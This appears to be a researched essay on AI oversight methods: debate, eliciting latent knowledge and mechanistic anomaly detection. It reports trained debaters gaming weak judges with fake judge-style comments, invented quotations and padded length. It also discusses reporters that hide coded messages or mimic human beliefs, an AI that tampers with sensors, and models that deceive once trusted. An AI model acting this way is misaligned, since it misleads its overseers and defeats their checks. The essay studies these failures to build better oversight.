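In 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed that a judge can settle a debate about a million-gate circuit by reading 23 bits. Their result uses doubly-efficient debate, in which Alice writes down the output of every gate and Bob can name one gate as wrong. The judge reads that gate's number, which takes 20 bits, and Alice's values for its output and two inputs, which take 3 more.

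More generally, for any problem that debate can efficiently settle, the judge needs to read at most a small multiple of log n bits, where n is the length of the question. This limit can't be much lower, because a judge who reads b bits can be influenced by at most 2^b different positions in the input. If the answer depends on a million bits of input, the judge must read at least 20.

Alice's full transcript may still be far too long for anyone to read. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who checks the disputed gate correctly. A gate is easy to check because it has only four possible inputs, but a real debate might end on a small question that is harder to judge, such as whether a contract clause is ambiguous or a study is flawed.

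Suppose a judge correctly evaluates 999 of every 1,000 steps in an argument. A million-step argument then contains about 1,000 steps that the judge would get wrong, and a dishonest debater needs to steer the debate to only one of them. Learned reward models fail in a similar way on the outputs that training selects.

### Errors that repeat

Asking more people removes human errors that are random noise. If 60 per cent of people answer a question correctly, the majority of 101 people chosen at random will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But if 60 per cent answer it wrongly, the majority will be wrong just as often. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors of this kind.

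In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Hilton and Irving argue that debate might still work despite systematic human errors. They treat human judgement as an oracle that gives each possible answer to a question with some probability. A procedure called M consults this oracle, usually by splitting a question into a tree of smaller ones and asking people the questions at the ends of the branches. M also covers choices such as how to train the judges and whether they hear counterarguments. Running M in full would take too much work, so debate is a less laborious way to get the answer M would have given.

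On this view, people don't have to answer every question correctly, but M has to give a safe answer even though some of the human answers are wrong, including some that are wrong every time. M could do this, for instance, by reaching the same conclusion through several different questions. Hilton and Irving title this part of the argument "Not too many errors in unknown places" and claim only a partial remedy.

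M fails if the same bias affects every question it relies on, just as a majority vote can fail when its evidence shares a source. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, which Irving co-wrote, warns that debate may fail because existing protocols have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

### People and models as judges

Early experiments on judges gave mixed results, according to the history in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Short debates about a reading passage didn't help people in 2022. In 2023 and 2024, other teams found that debate helped both human and model judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. The usual baseline was consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. A Google DeepMind team tested model judges in 2024 without hiding anything from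 them, and debate no longer reliably beat a judge answering alone. So part of the earlier gain probably came from debaters supplying missing evidence, rather than from the judge getting better at checking arguments.

Carro and colleagues studied whether debate can correct a judge who starts out wrong. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. They recruited 507 people and balanced the groups so that about half of each group began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. In the main set-up, each person picked a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again.

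People chose the true statement 41.3 per cent of the time before reading a debate and 57.6 per cent afterwards. Accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent after consultancy. The 507 people were spread over five set-ups, so each comparison rests on about a hundred people, and the debate group had more room to improve because it started lower. Letting small groups vote, with each vote weighted by the voter's confidence, raised group accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

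Models mostly didn't benefit. GPT-5.2 went from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9, a drop that could be chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5. Carro and colleagues think most of the models already knew the facts and had little to gain. If so, we can learn little from these results about how a judge would do on questions beyond its knowledge.

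They also told some models to hold a true or a false belief about the topic, and had panels of seven judges discuss each debate. When all seven judges were copies of Sonnet, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5 per cent of the time and corrected a wrong one 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up a right answer 11.1 per cent of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8 per cent of the time. The mixed panels also had more varied personas, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the result fits the worry about correlated errors, because copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes.

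### When a critic helps

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested judges on programming and logic problems with checkable answers. One model proposed a solution, and another copy of it acted as critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, the proposer argued for its solution with no critic.

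Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying right solutions and identifying wrong ones. They also reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the solution itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic | Judge checked the solution itself, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
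| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (may be chance) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (may be chance) | 67% → 53% |

(With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first row shrank to 7.3 points.)

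In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge kept checking for itself. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic said instead of testing it. Because there were only five pairs, and the two conditions held or failed together in each, the experiment can't show which matters more.

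A reader of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post presenting these results, objected that macro-F1 can be misleading. If half the solutions are correct, a judge that approves a random half of them scores 0.50, while one that approves a random 90 per cent scores about 0.40. Debate could therefore raise the score just by making judges approve less often, but then they would also reject more correct solutions. In the three successful pairs, judges with a critic approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as judges without one.

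The same reader pointed out that this critic is free to agree, so it resembles an assistant to the judge more than an opponent. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when the critic has a reason to mislead. Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals changed few verdicts. In theory, having many turns lets a judge evaluate harder questions, but these tasks may not have needed them.

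### Debaters trained to win

None of the debaters in these two studies had been trained for debate, so the results are weak evidence about debaters that have. Training might teach honest critics to explain errors better, or teach dishonest ones to exploit the judge. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) reports a small test that used best-of-n sampling in place of training. On ten programming problems, choosing the solutions that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, and adding a critic removed this effect.

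In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used actual reinforcement learning to train a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The model played both Alice, who solved the problem, and Bob, who attacked her solution. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

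Without Bob, Alice's reward rose while her accuracy fell, as in the overoptimisation experiments. She learned to insert comments that looked like the judge's own, and by 30 per cent of the way through training about 90 per cent of her solutions contained them. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and Alice's accuracy didn't collapse. Her accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without Bob and 77.3 when she trained on the right answers.

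This is the best evidence so far that debate can protect a weak judge during training, but the result depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues think training with debate will produce debaters that exploit the judge unless something restricts them. Limits of up to 150 words worked, though they also leave an honest critic less room to explain a subtle error.

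Their instructions to Bob made little difference. Even when they told him to confirm correct solutions, he learned to attack nearly everything, because his reward was higher when Alice lost. When they weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and shortening its answers, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and the judge often accepted them. Letting Alice rebut Bob partly made up for the judge's weakness, so later turns can matter in training even if they added little in the tests by Elasky and colleagues.

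Kenton and colleagues tested whether play had settled by matching versions of Alice and Bob from slightly different stages of training. Later versions beat earlier ones at first, but after about 40 per cent of training neither side clearly improved, and they didn't seem to be cycling through strategies. However, when the researchers trained Bob separately with the right answers, he learned to classify solutions accurately but was slow to learn how to convince the judge. Bob may therefore have stopped improving because the judge was hard to persuade, not because he had found the best critiques.

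The task also had two advantages that are missing from the questions debate is meant for. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems by itself, and each problem had a definite answer.

### Learning from a judge nobody fully knows

The usual proofs assume that the debaters know how the judge will rule on any argument. In training, they have to learn this one verdict at a time, and nobody tells them the true answers. Lechner and colleagues model this mathematically. In each round, a proposer answers a question and defends the answer against a responder, and then both see the judge's verdict. Lechner and colleagues count how often the proposer's answer is wrong.

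They first show that scoring debaters by wins and losses can fail. If the proposer might always be right, any responder loses every debate in the worst case, so by that standard a useless strategy is as good as any other. In their example, a proposer can start with a wrong answer and a bad argument and keep both forever because the responder never exposes them. On average, at least a quarter of the answers are wrong. The fix, known as minimising regret, is to ignore losses that the responder couldn't have avoided. With that change, the average number of mistakes is at most 1.5, however many rounds there are.

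The corrected score also fails in another example, which has two kinds of question. On the first kind, everyone knows the right answer, but this judge accepts only one of the two arguments for it, and which one changes without any pattern. A proposer who has to guess loses half of these debates. The second kind is a single question that keeps coming up, and the judge always rules correctly on it whatever the debaters say.

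A proposer who ignores those verdicts and keeps guessing loses half of those debates as well. Its worst case is no worse than before, so it counts as playing optimally even though half its answers may be wrong. Debaters who cooperate to minimize mistakes learn the answer from the first verdict, so they make at most one mistake.

The example is contrived, and a real training run would probably pick up the easy answer, but it shows that optimal play, by the debaters' own score, doesn't guarantee learning. Lechner and colleagues suggest more research on cooperating debaters. However, in their theory both debaters aim to get the answer right, and debate was designed for AI systems whose aims nobody can vouch for.

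The effect of wrong verdicts is more worrying because it appears even when the debaters cooperate. Let d be the most mistakes the best non-random strategy can make when every verdict is correct. If k verdicts are wrong, every strategy makes on the order of dk mistakes for some kinds of judge. For any kind of judge with a finite d, a randomised strategy based on majority votes makes at most 16dk mistakes on average.

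In ordinary online learning, the learner sees an answer after each question, and all but k of these answers are correct. It then makes at most about k + √(kL) + L mistakes, ignoring constants, where L plays the role of d. Suppose that d and L are both 10, and that 1,000 of 100,000 debate verdicts, or of 100,000 answers in ordinary learning, are wrong. Ordinary learning then makes at most roughly 1,100 mistakes, or about 1 per cent, while learning from debate can make on the order of 10,000, or 10 per cent.

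One source of the difficulty is that a debater sees only the verdict and never learns whether its answer was right, so it can't use its past mistakes to work out which verdicts to distrust. More training may not help either. If a judge is wrong about a fixed share of questions, k grows with the number of rounds, and the share of wrong answers may never fall to the judge's error rate. The d·k result is a worst case, and nobody has measured d for a real judge.

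### Winning with true claims

Debate can go wrong even if the judge rules correctly and the debaters play well. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. One debater correctly argues that it is, but also wants people to blame neglected maintenance. It can choose true evidence to support that explanation and still win. Its opponent gains no reward by objecting, because the reward depends only on whether the bridge is unsafe.

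Holland and colleagues measure this with mutual information, the number of bits by which a transcript reduces uncertainty about a hidden fact. A yes-or-no fact with even odds carries one bit of uncertainty. If a transcript moves a reader from 50 to 75 per cent confidence in the correct answer, it has disclosed about 0.19 bits. The measure covers what a reader could work out from the transcript, so it doesn't show that anyone would notice the hint or believe it.

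Holland and colleagues analyse doubly-efficient debate, in which Alice states a probability at each step and Bob objects if it is too far from the truth. Alice can reveal a hidden fact by shifting every probability slightly upwards if the fact is true and slightly downwards if it is false. Shifts below a certain size barely affect her chance of winning. But the information she reveals grows at least in proportion to the number of steps and to the square of the shift, until she has revealed everything. A shift one-tenth as large therefore needs a hundred times as many steps to reveal as much, and long debates have many steps. The result is mathematical, and Holland and colleagues didn't test it on AI systems.

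As a remedy, Holland and colleagues also let Bob object to a steady lean across many recent steps, even if each step alone is close enough to the truth. Averaging over 100 steps exposes a lean about ten times smaller than a check on one step can. This gives the judge more to examine, and they claim the remedy works only for the kind of lean they studied. Leans in opposite directions would cancel out in the average and escape the check. The check also requires a probability for every step, whereas the debater in the bridge example slants the case only by choosing which true facts to mention.

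## Can a model be trained to report what it knows?

A debater can win with only true claims while leaving out the fact the judge most needs. Overseers wouldn't have to rely on an opponent to supply that fact if they could question a model directly and get answers based on everything it had worked out. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to answer this way. They wrote the report for the Alignment Research Center, a research group Christiano founded. They call this knowledge latent because it shapes the model's output without appearing in it.

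The report holds that a method should work however capable the model becomes and however it represents the world. It goes through a series of proposals and shows how each could fall short of this standard, but it doesn't offer a finished method.

### A diamond, a camera and a reporter

The report's example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. An AI runs the machinery using a network called the predictor. The predictor takes the start of a camera's video and a plan of action, then predicts the rest of the video. The AI searches through many plans and carries out the one whose predicted video people would rate highest.

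Many of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people judge them by the video. A plan that feeds the camera a false picture then gets the same rating as one that keeps the diamond safe. This is partial observability again, but here the missing information already exists inside the AI. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond because somebody will tamper with the camera, its internal calculation must reflect the tampering somehow.

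Extra cameras might help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues didn't want to rely on them because overseers would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI.

Their alternative is a reporter, an additional part of the network that reads the predictor's internal activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the reporter answered honestly, people could reject any plan that involves tampering, even if they didn't understand how the tampering worked.

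The obvious way to train a reporter is to use simple situations, where people are sure what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly in complicated ones. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes this baseline as plausible at first sight, because the predictor has already computed what is going on, and putting that into words may be the easiest way for the reporter to answer.

### Two reporters with the same training score

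To see what else training might produce, Christiano and colleagues assumed that the predictor and people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net consists of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a rule for how likely its values are, given the values of the variables that point to it. For example, whether a thief comes affects whether the diamond is on the pedestal, which affects what the camera shows. Inference means fixing the observed variables and working out how likely each value of the others is.

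A direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human ones. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether that position is inside the vault. A human simulator uses only the plan and the video to do inference in the human Bayes net, and reports what a person who saw them would believe.

Four cases show the difference:

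| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Can people label the case correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| A thief tapes a photograph of it over the lens, crookedly, and takes it | A crooked photograph | No | No | Yes |
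| A thief feeds the camera a perfect false picture and takes it | The diamond | No | Yes | No |

Both reporters answer the first three cases correctly, so each has a training error of zero. More cases like these would leave them tied. Their answers differ only in the case of the false picture, which people can't label reliably. If that case were included in the training data, the deceived labeller would write "yes", and the human simulator would score better than the honest reporter.

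Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling mistakes aside, because they thought care and AI assistance might make them very rare and because the baseline can fail without any. Even with perfect labels, the result depends on which of the two reporters training happens to favor. The baseline therefore assumes that training on correct answers to easy questions will produce honest answers to hard ones, which the data can't guarantee. If training produces the human simulator, the AI will again tamper whenever that is easier than protecting the diamond.

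### The builder and the breaker

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes its research method as a game. A builder proposes a training strategy, and a breaker describes a possible world in which it fails. The builder says which reporter the strategy should produce in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that it might produce instead. If the builder shows that the breaker's story is inconsistent, the breaker must find another. Otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy.

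The breaker's world can be unlikely, but the failure must be clear, which means that the question is straightforward, the answer is plainly wrong, and the model knows the right one. The game sets this demanding standard because a strategy that depends on AI systems being unable to outsmart people could fail soon after they can, leaving little time to replace it. People can also test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment.

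### Better labels

The first proposals tried to find labelled cases that a human simulator would get wrong. In one, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the results. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws a person could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and uses flaw 9, while an observer checks for flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that copies the observer gets this case wrong, unlike an honest one.

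The breaker responds with a reporter that still reasons only in human terms, but more thoroughly than any observer. It checks for all 100 flaws and gets every training case right. It fails later, when the AI uses some physical effect in the camera's memory chips that nobody has thought of. The proposal had treated one observer's limits as the limits of human understanding.

The next idea was to use AI to raise those limits. Debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling are meant to help people understand more, and Christiano and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that they work perfectly. People could then operate the vault and label the results with the best understanding these methods could give them. Even then, training a network to predict how proteins fold may take far less computing power than training one that can also explain why they fold that way. If so, the predictor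 will contain information that people can't learn from their assistants using a similar amount of computing power.

This counterexample suggests a limit on debate. Even if the judge makes no mistakes and no argument is obfuscated, debate may give people only the knowledge that human-style reasoning can reach with the same resources, while a model trained on data might have learned more.

The last proposal in this group, imitative generalisation, lets people benefit from the efficiency of training. It searches for the change to people's model of the world that would most help them predict what happens next. People adopt that change and use it to label cases. But the best model for prediction might have no variable that means "diamond". People could then predict the video extremely well but have no way to tell whether the diamond was there. The proposal depends on the best predictive model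 keeping the concepts that people ask about.

### Finding the diamond in an unfamiliar model

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" calls the remaining difficulty ontology identification. An ontology is the set of things a model takes the world to be made of. In this special case of the problem, the predictor only does inference, and its model of the world corresponds to the human one, but nobody knows how.

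A simple example of a mismatch is a person who thinks in terms of solid objects and an AI that thinks in terms of atoms. Christiano and colleagues didn't expect the mismatch to be that simple, and worried more about models whose inner workings don't divide into anything people would recognise as concepts, as already seems partly true of large language models.

Finding the correspondence may still be easier than building the model from scratch. The report compares the task to receiving the code of a simulation that contains our world. Working out the rules unaided might take tens of thousands of years, but people who could watch the program run might match its parts to familiar things in a few years. The report's question is how those people could tell that a match was right, since a human simulator also produces one that looks right.

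They were unsure how much of the remaining difficulty this covers, and said it might be 50 per cent or 5. A predictor might also train smaller models of its own or make plans while it runs, and a reporter trained on the outer network might miss the knowledge in those models or plans.

### Making dishonesty expensive

If labels can't separate the two reporters, training could favor whichever reporter is simpler or faster. Each such proposal adds a penalty to the training score, and works only if the penalty is larger for the human simulator than for the direct translator. The breaker therefore looks for a predictor for which the direct translator, which answers honestly, gets the larger penalty.

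**Complexity.** A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think. A direct translator needs only a dictionary, but that dictionary can grow without limit. The report's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three fixed rules. People in that world can't see single cells, only the number of live cells in each large block, and they know objects by their size and how they move. The predictor tracks every cell, so the direct translator must store the exact cell pattern of each object. The entry for an object of a million cells is very long, but the human rule for how the object moves is hardly longer than the rule for a small one.

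**Computation time.** Training could favor reporters that use less computation, since the human simulator has to reason its way to each answer while the direct translator can reuse inference the predictor has already done. This fails if the human reasoning is easy on the training questions. With a predictor of 10¹³ variables, the direct translator might have to look at many of them for every answer, while the computation needed to simulate a person stays the same. Harder questions might help, but some, such as decoding an encrypted message, would be too hard for both reporters. Christiano and colleagues considered this the most promising proposal up to that point, because someone might still find questions that are hard only for the simulator.

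One proposal penalizes a reporter for depending on late variables, by counting all the computation needed to produce the values it reads. The human simulator needs the predicted video, which is the last thing the predictor computes, while the direct translator can read its answer from earlier steps. The counterexample is a robber who first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and then decides whether to steal it. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is there, but whether it will be stolen is still undecided. A reporter that stops as soon as either the truth or people's belief is settled will say "yes" before an honest reporter could answer, and so receive a smaller penalty. The proposal therefore assumes that the truth is always settled before people's belief about it.

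A direct translator works with only one particular predictor, as a dictionary works for only one language, while a human simulator works with any predictor that produces videos. Penalising reporters that work with many predictors should therefore favor honesty. But a human simulator could avoid the penalty by memorising its own predictor and giving nonsense answers when paired with any other. A predictor that follows simple rules, like those of the Game of Life, takes little space to memorise, even when it has an enormous number of variables.

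**Inconsistency between answers.** Suppose a plan includes a harmless-looking step that corrupts the camera. Given that step, the predictor gives tampering a 49 per cent chance and the vault stopping the thief a 1 per cent chance, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. A person who doesn't know what the step does gives each a 1 per cent chance, and on seeing the diamond thinks the two explanations equally likely. A human simulator will therefore report tampering in about 25 per cent of cases and a successful defence in another 25 per cent, but almost never both. If the two reports were independent, they would occur together in about 6 per cent of cases. Someone who compared many answers could notice that they almost never do, and suspect that the reporter was guessing from the video.

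A more careful human simulator could run the same checks and adjust its answers to pass them, but it would need to know where people's expectations are wrong. Running the predictor many times would reveal this but take a lot of computation. A rough model only twice as big as the human one might be enough, and the predictor could be a trillion times bigger. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" calls this argument "very far from watertight" and suggests that some consistency check might still make honesty the easiest strategy.

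### The prize

In January 2022, the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a strategy for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) that survived every counterexample already published, even if a new counterexample could defeat it. According to the Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, the first 30 proposals earned eight people a total of $70,000. The Center's *ELK prize results*, published that March, lists 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The organisers were surprised by how many entrants had arrived at ideas the Center had already considered.

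One popular idea was to reward the reporter when its answers help another AI, for example in guessing the predictor's internal activations. Unlike a human simulator's answers, honest ones give the second AI information about what happened behind a false picture. But a reporter could hide a code in its choice of words. Entrants dealt with this by restricting the reporter to a few possible answers and requiring those answers to be consistent. The breaker then had the reporter hide the code in its answers about facts that nobody can check. The Center's extreme example is what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Whenever tampering is possible, the video also leaves more relevant facts open, including whether any tampering happened.

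Sam Marks proposed penalising sudden changes in the reporter's answers. In a hypothetical series of thefts, the thief raises a screen showing a false picture, taking half as long each time. By the tenth theft, the screen goes up between two frames of the video, so no viewer could notice. An honest reporter gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth thefts, while a human simulator switches abruptly from "stolen" to "safe". The penalty works if similar situations have similar representations inside the predictor, but they may not. If the predictor stores its picture of the world as sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes the network's internal state, even though the sentence now describes a very different situation.

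Several winners tried to limit how much of the predictor the reporter could read. If the reporter chooses which parts to read, the robber who rigs the camera first is again a counterexample, because the reporter may need less information to predict what people will believe than to work out what is true. If the reporter always reads the same parts, it may miss the answer, because a predictor might store a given fact in a different place each time.

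Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer suggested compressing the predictor's state until it could be used to answer questions but no longer revealed the video. The Center replied that the most compact summary might come from simulating human beliefs, because such a summary can drop everything that people wouldn't understand. It acknowledged that computing this summary might not be feasible, and that the proposal does make a bad reporter's job harder.

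### Are the counterexamples too strange to matter?

No real network is a tidy Bayes net, and a predictor with a trillion times as many variables as a human mind, all governed by a few short rules, sounds contrived. Christiano and colleagues anticipated this objection. Their main reply is that a worst-case method must work in every possible case, and such a predictor is possible. They also thought that a messy real predictor would probably do something like inference in a Bayes net, along with much else. It would be odd, they argued, if a reporter worked on the messy predictor but failed on the simple version. They had also found similar counterexamples in the other simple test cases they tried.

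This is a convincing account of what a guarantee would require, but it gives much less information about how often real training would produce a human simulator. The Center's call for entries says that such situations "may or may not come up in practice", and the report accepts that the baseline might work.

The meaning of "knowing better" is also in question. In the comments on the Alignment Research Center report *ARC's first technical report*, Charlie Steiner doubted that even "the same diamond" has a meaning independent of how people model the world. Ramana Kumar doubted that a question could have a clear answer if no observation could settle it. One of the report's authors replied to Kumar that they had no precise definition of an unambiguous question, and saw no pressing need for one because it was easy to find clear cases in which the existing proposals failed. The report gives the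 example of a chair that somebody secretly replaces with an identical one. People might argue about what counts as the same chair, but the statement "it looks the same because nothing happened to it" is plainly false.

For practical use, Christiano and colleagues recommended training many reporters with different data and penalties, and distrusting a plan if any of them reported tampering. This requires only one reporter to be honest about each kind of tampering, but there might be none. They thought the approach could plausibly work in straightforward cases but would almost certainly break down for large enough models that plan or learn internally.

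Experiments on current language models can test a related skill. Researchers can train a model to use a fact while denying that it knows it, then see whether a method elicits the fact. Because they planted the fact, they can tell when a method succeeds, so these tests are useful for comparing methods. But people already understand a planted secret and can put it into words. A method that recovered every planted secret might still fail in the report's worst case, where the model's knowledge has no simple translation into human terms and nobody can check the answer. Researchers who choose a method because they recognise its answers as right could end up with one that finds the human simulator.

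Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 per cent, and the report expressed hope for significant progress by the end of 2022. In January 2025, LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* still described the problem as open. The idea in the report that most excited its authors, to look at why a reporter's answers are consistent, was also among the vaguest. An honest reporter's answers fit together because of how the predictor works, while a human simulator's fit together because it searches for a consistent story. Using that difference would require a way to explain a network's behavior, and finding one became the Center's next project.

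## Why did the Alignment Research Center turn from training honest reporters to explaining model behaviour?

The counterexamples in the 2021 report showed only that nobody could rule out training producing a human simulator. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wanted an argument that would hold for any predictor, but the report's penalties on dishonest reporters couldn't provide one.

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which Christiano published in November 2022, describes a year in which ARC moved almost entirely to one idea from the report, looking at the reasons behind a model's consistent behavior. In the comments under the post, ARC described the earlier proposals as simple options that had avoided the hard philosophical questions.

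Christiano didn't claim the failures in the counterexamples were likely. In small test worlds, such as a grid where a robot guards a diamond, he expected training a reporter on labelled cases to work. He also thought that existing models pose no hard instances of the problem, and that some of the hardest imaginable cases might defeat every method, because training couldn't find an honest reporter even with perfect labels. So the counterexamples mainly changed what the Center was trying to prove.

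### Appearing safe for the usual reason

The new approach, mechanistic anomaly detection, doesn't need a reporter. In the vault example it works like this:

1. Collect cases in which the predictor forecasts that the camera will show the diamond, and in which people have made sure that nobody tampered with anything.
2. Find an explanation of why the predictor makes this forecast in those cases.
3. When a new plan leads to the same forecast, check whether the explanation covers it.
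4. If it doesn't, reject the plan or examine it more closely.

The explanation must be mechanistic, meaning it starts from the predictor's weights and the kind of inputs it receives. Saying that the predictor learned to match reality would be true, but that would apply equally when the predictor correctly forecasts a fake picture.

One explanation for an unchanging picture of a diamond is that the cameras record light reflected from an arrangement of atoms that doesn't change. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance, so the explanation doesn't cover this case. ARC argues that it wouldn't cover even a copy accurate to the last atom. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't move them, whereas the swap is a large disturbance that happened to put everything back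 as it was.

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for inputs that the model handles in an unusual way, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for inputs that are themselves unusual. Christiano hoped the mechanistic method would also catch a model that answers honestly to survive training and starts lying once people rely on it.

### Harmless plans that look suspicious

The predictor may give tampering a small probability even on the trusted cases, so a complete explanation of its forecasts would include tampering. ARC therefore proposes choosing a small number ε that is larger than the share of the forecasts due to tampering. The method flags a new case if it is left uncovered by any part of the explanation that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behavior on trusted cases.

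For example, suppose the diamond appears safe 99.4 per cent of the time because nobody tries to steal it, 0.5 per cent because a defence stops a thief, and 0.1 per cent because of tampering. With ε at 0.2 per cent, the explanation must include the defence but can leave out tampering, so the method accepts new cases of the defence and flags tampering. With ε at 1 per cent, the explanation can leave out both, so the method flags both. The method therefore works only if ε is larger than the share of tampering but smaller than the share of each legitimate reason.

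This is worse if nobody tries to steal the diamond in the trusted cases, because a brilliant new defence looks as suspicious as tampering. People want powerful AI systems partly because they might think of such defences. Christiano suggested using a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. After a successful defence, the camera and the plate agree because the diamond is there, whereas after tampering they agree because somebody deceived each of them. The method could look for an explanation that accounts for each reading separately but not for their agreement, and such an explanation should exist only after tampering. The Center set this idea aside until it had a better account of what an explanation is.

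### Estimates that change when someone finds a correlation

Proof is too strict a standard for these explanations, since nobody expects to prove that a network simulating physics will keep a diamond in place. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) instead propose heuristic arguments, which are reasoned estimates that treat quantities as independent unless someone gives a reason not to. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), the mathematician Terence Tao had already used this idea in 2012 to argue that the ABC conjecture in number theory is probably true.

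Twin primes, primes that differ by 2 such as 11 and 13, show how such an estimate works. Near a number n, about one number in ln n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near a million, that is about 1 in 14. If the primality of n and of n + 2 were independent, the chance that both are prime would be about 1/(ln n)². Adding up these chances for the numbers below a million gives an estimate of about 6,250 pairs.

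Someone then points out that every prime n above 2 is odd, so n + 2 is odd too. This doubles the chance that n + 2 is prime and raises the estimate to about 12,500. A third of all numbers are multiples of 3, but when n is a prime above 3, n + 2 is a multiple of 3 half the time, which lowers the estimate by a quarter, to about 9,370. Similar corrections for 5, 7 and all the larger primes bring it to about 8,250, close to the true count of 8,169.

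A correct proof stays correct whatever anyone adds to it, but a new observation can change a heuristic argument's estimate, sometimes making it worse before later observations improve it. The fact about odd numbers is true, yet it raises the estimate from 6,250 to 12,500, which is further from the true count. Someone who mentioned only the correlations that suited them could push an estimate a long way.

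Christiano and colleagues therefore look for a heuristic estimator, a procedure that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns an estimate. They list conditions it should meet and describe a simple version that is inadequate. Their main open problem is whether any estimator can accept good arguments without also accepting spurious ones.

### Does every outrageous coincidence have a reason?

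Even a perfect estimator would be of little use if some behaviours had no explanation. The Center believes that behaviours do have explanations, based on a principle stated by the mathematician Timothy Gowers, that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For example, if the digit 3 made up 11 per cent of the digits of π instead of 10, one would expect there to be a reason.

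ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which are arrangements of logic gates in which every output comes from exactly one input. Such a circuit only shuffles the possible strings of bits. The coincidence is that, in a circuit on 3n bits, no input ending in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros.

With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit shuffled strings at random, each of these inputs would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about a thousand should do so. The chance that none does is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵ (in general, roughly e^(−2ⁿ)). Yet such circuits exist. One example is a circuit that flips every bit, and the explanation is that it turns the zeros at the end into ones.

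The conjecture says that there is a polynomial-time checker, which receives a circuit and a hint, with two properties:

- For every circuit with the coincidence, some hint of polynomial length makes the checker accept.
- For 99 per cent of random circuits, no hint makes it accept.

If the 99 were 100, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. In the banquet example, that would mean there is a short proof whenever no seating plan works. Most specialists doubt that NP = coNP. The conjecture is weaker because it allows the checker to accept a few circuits that don't have the coincidence.

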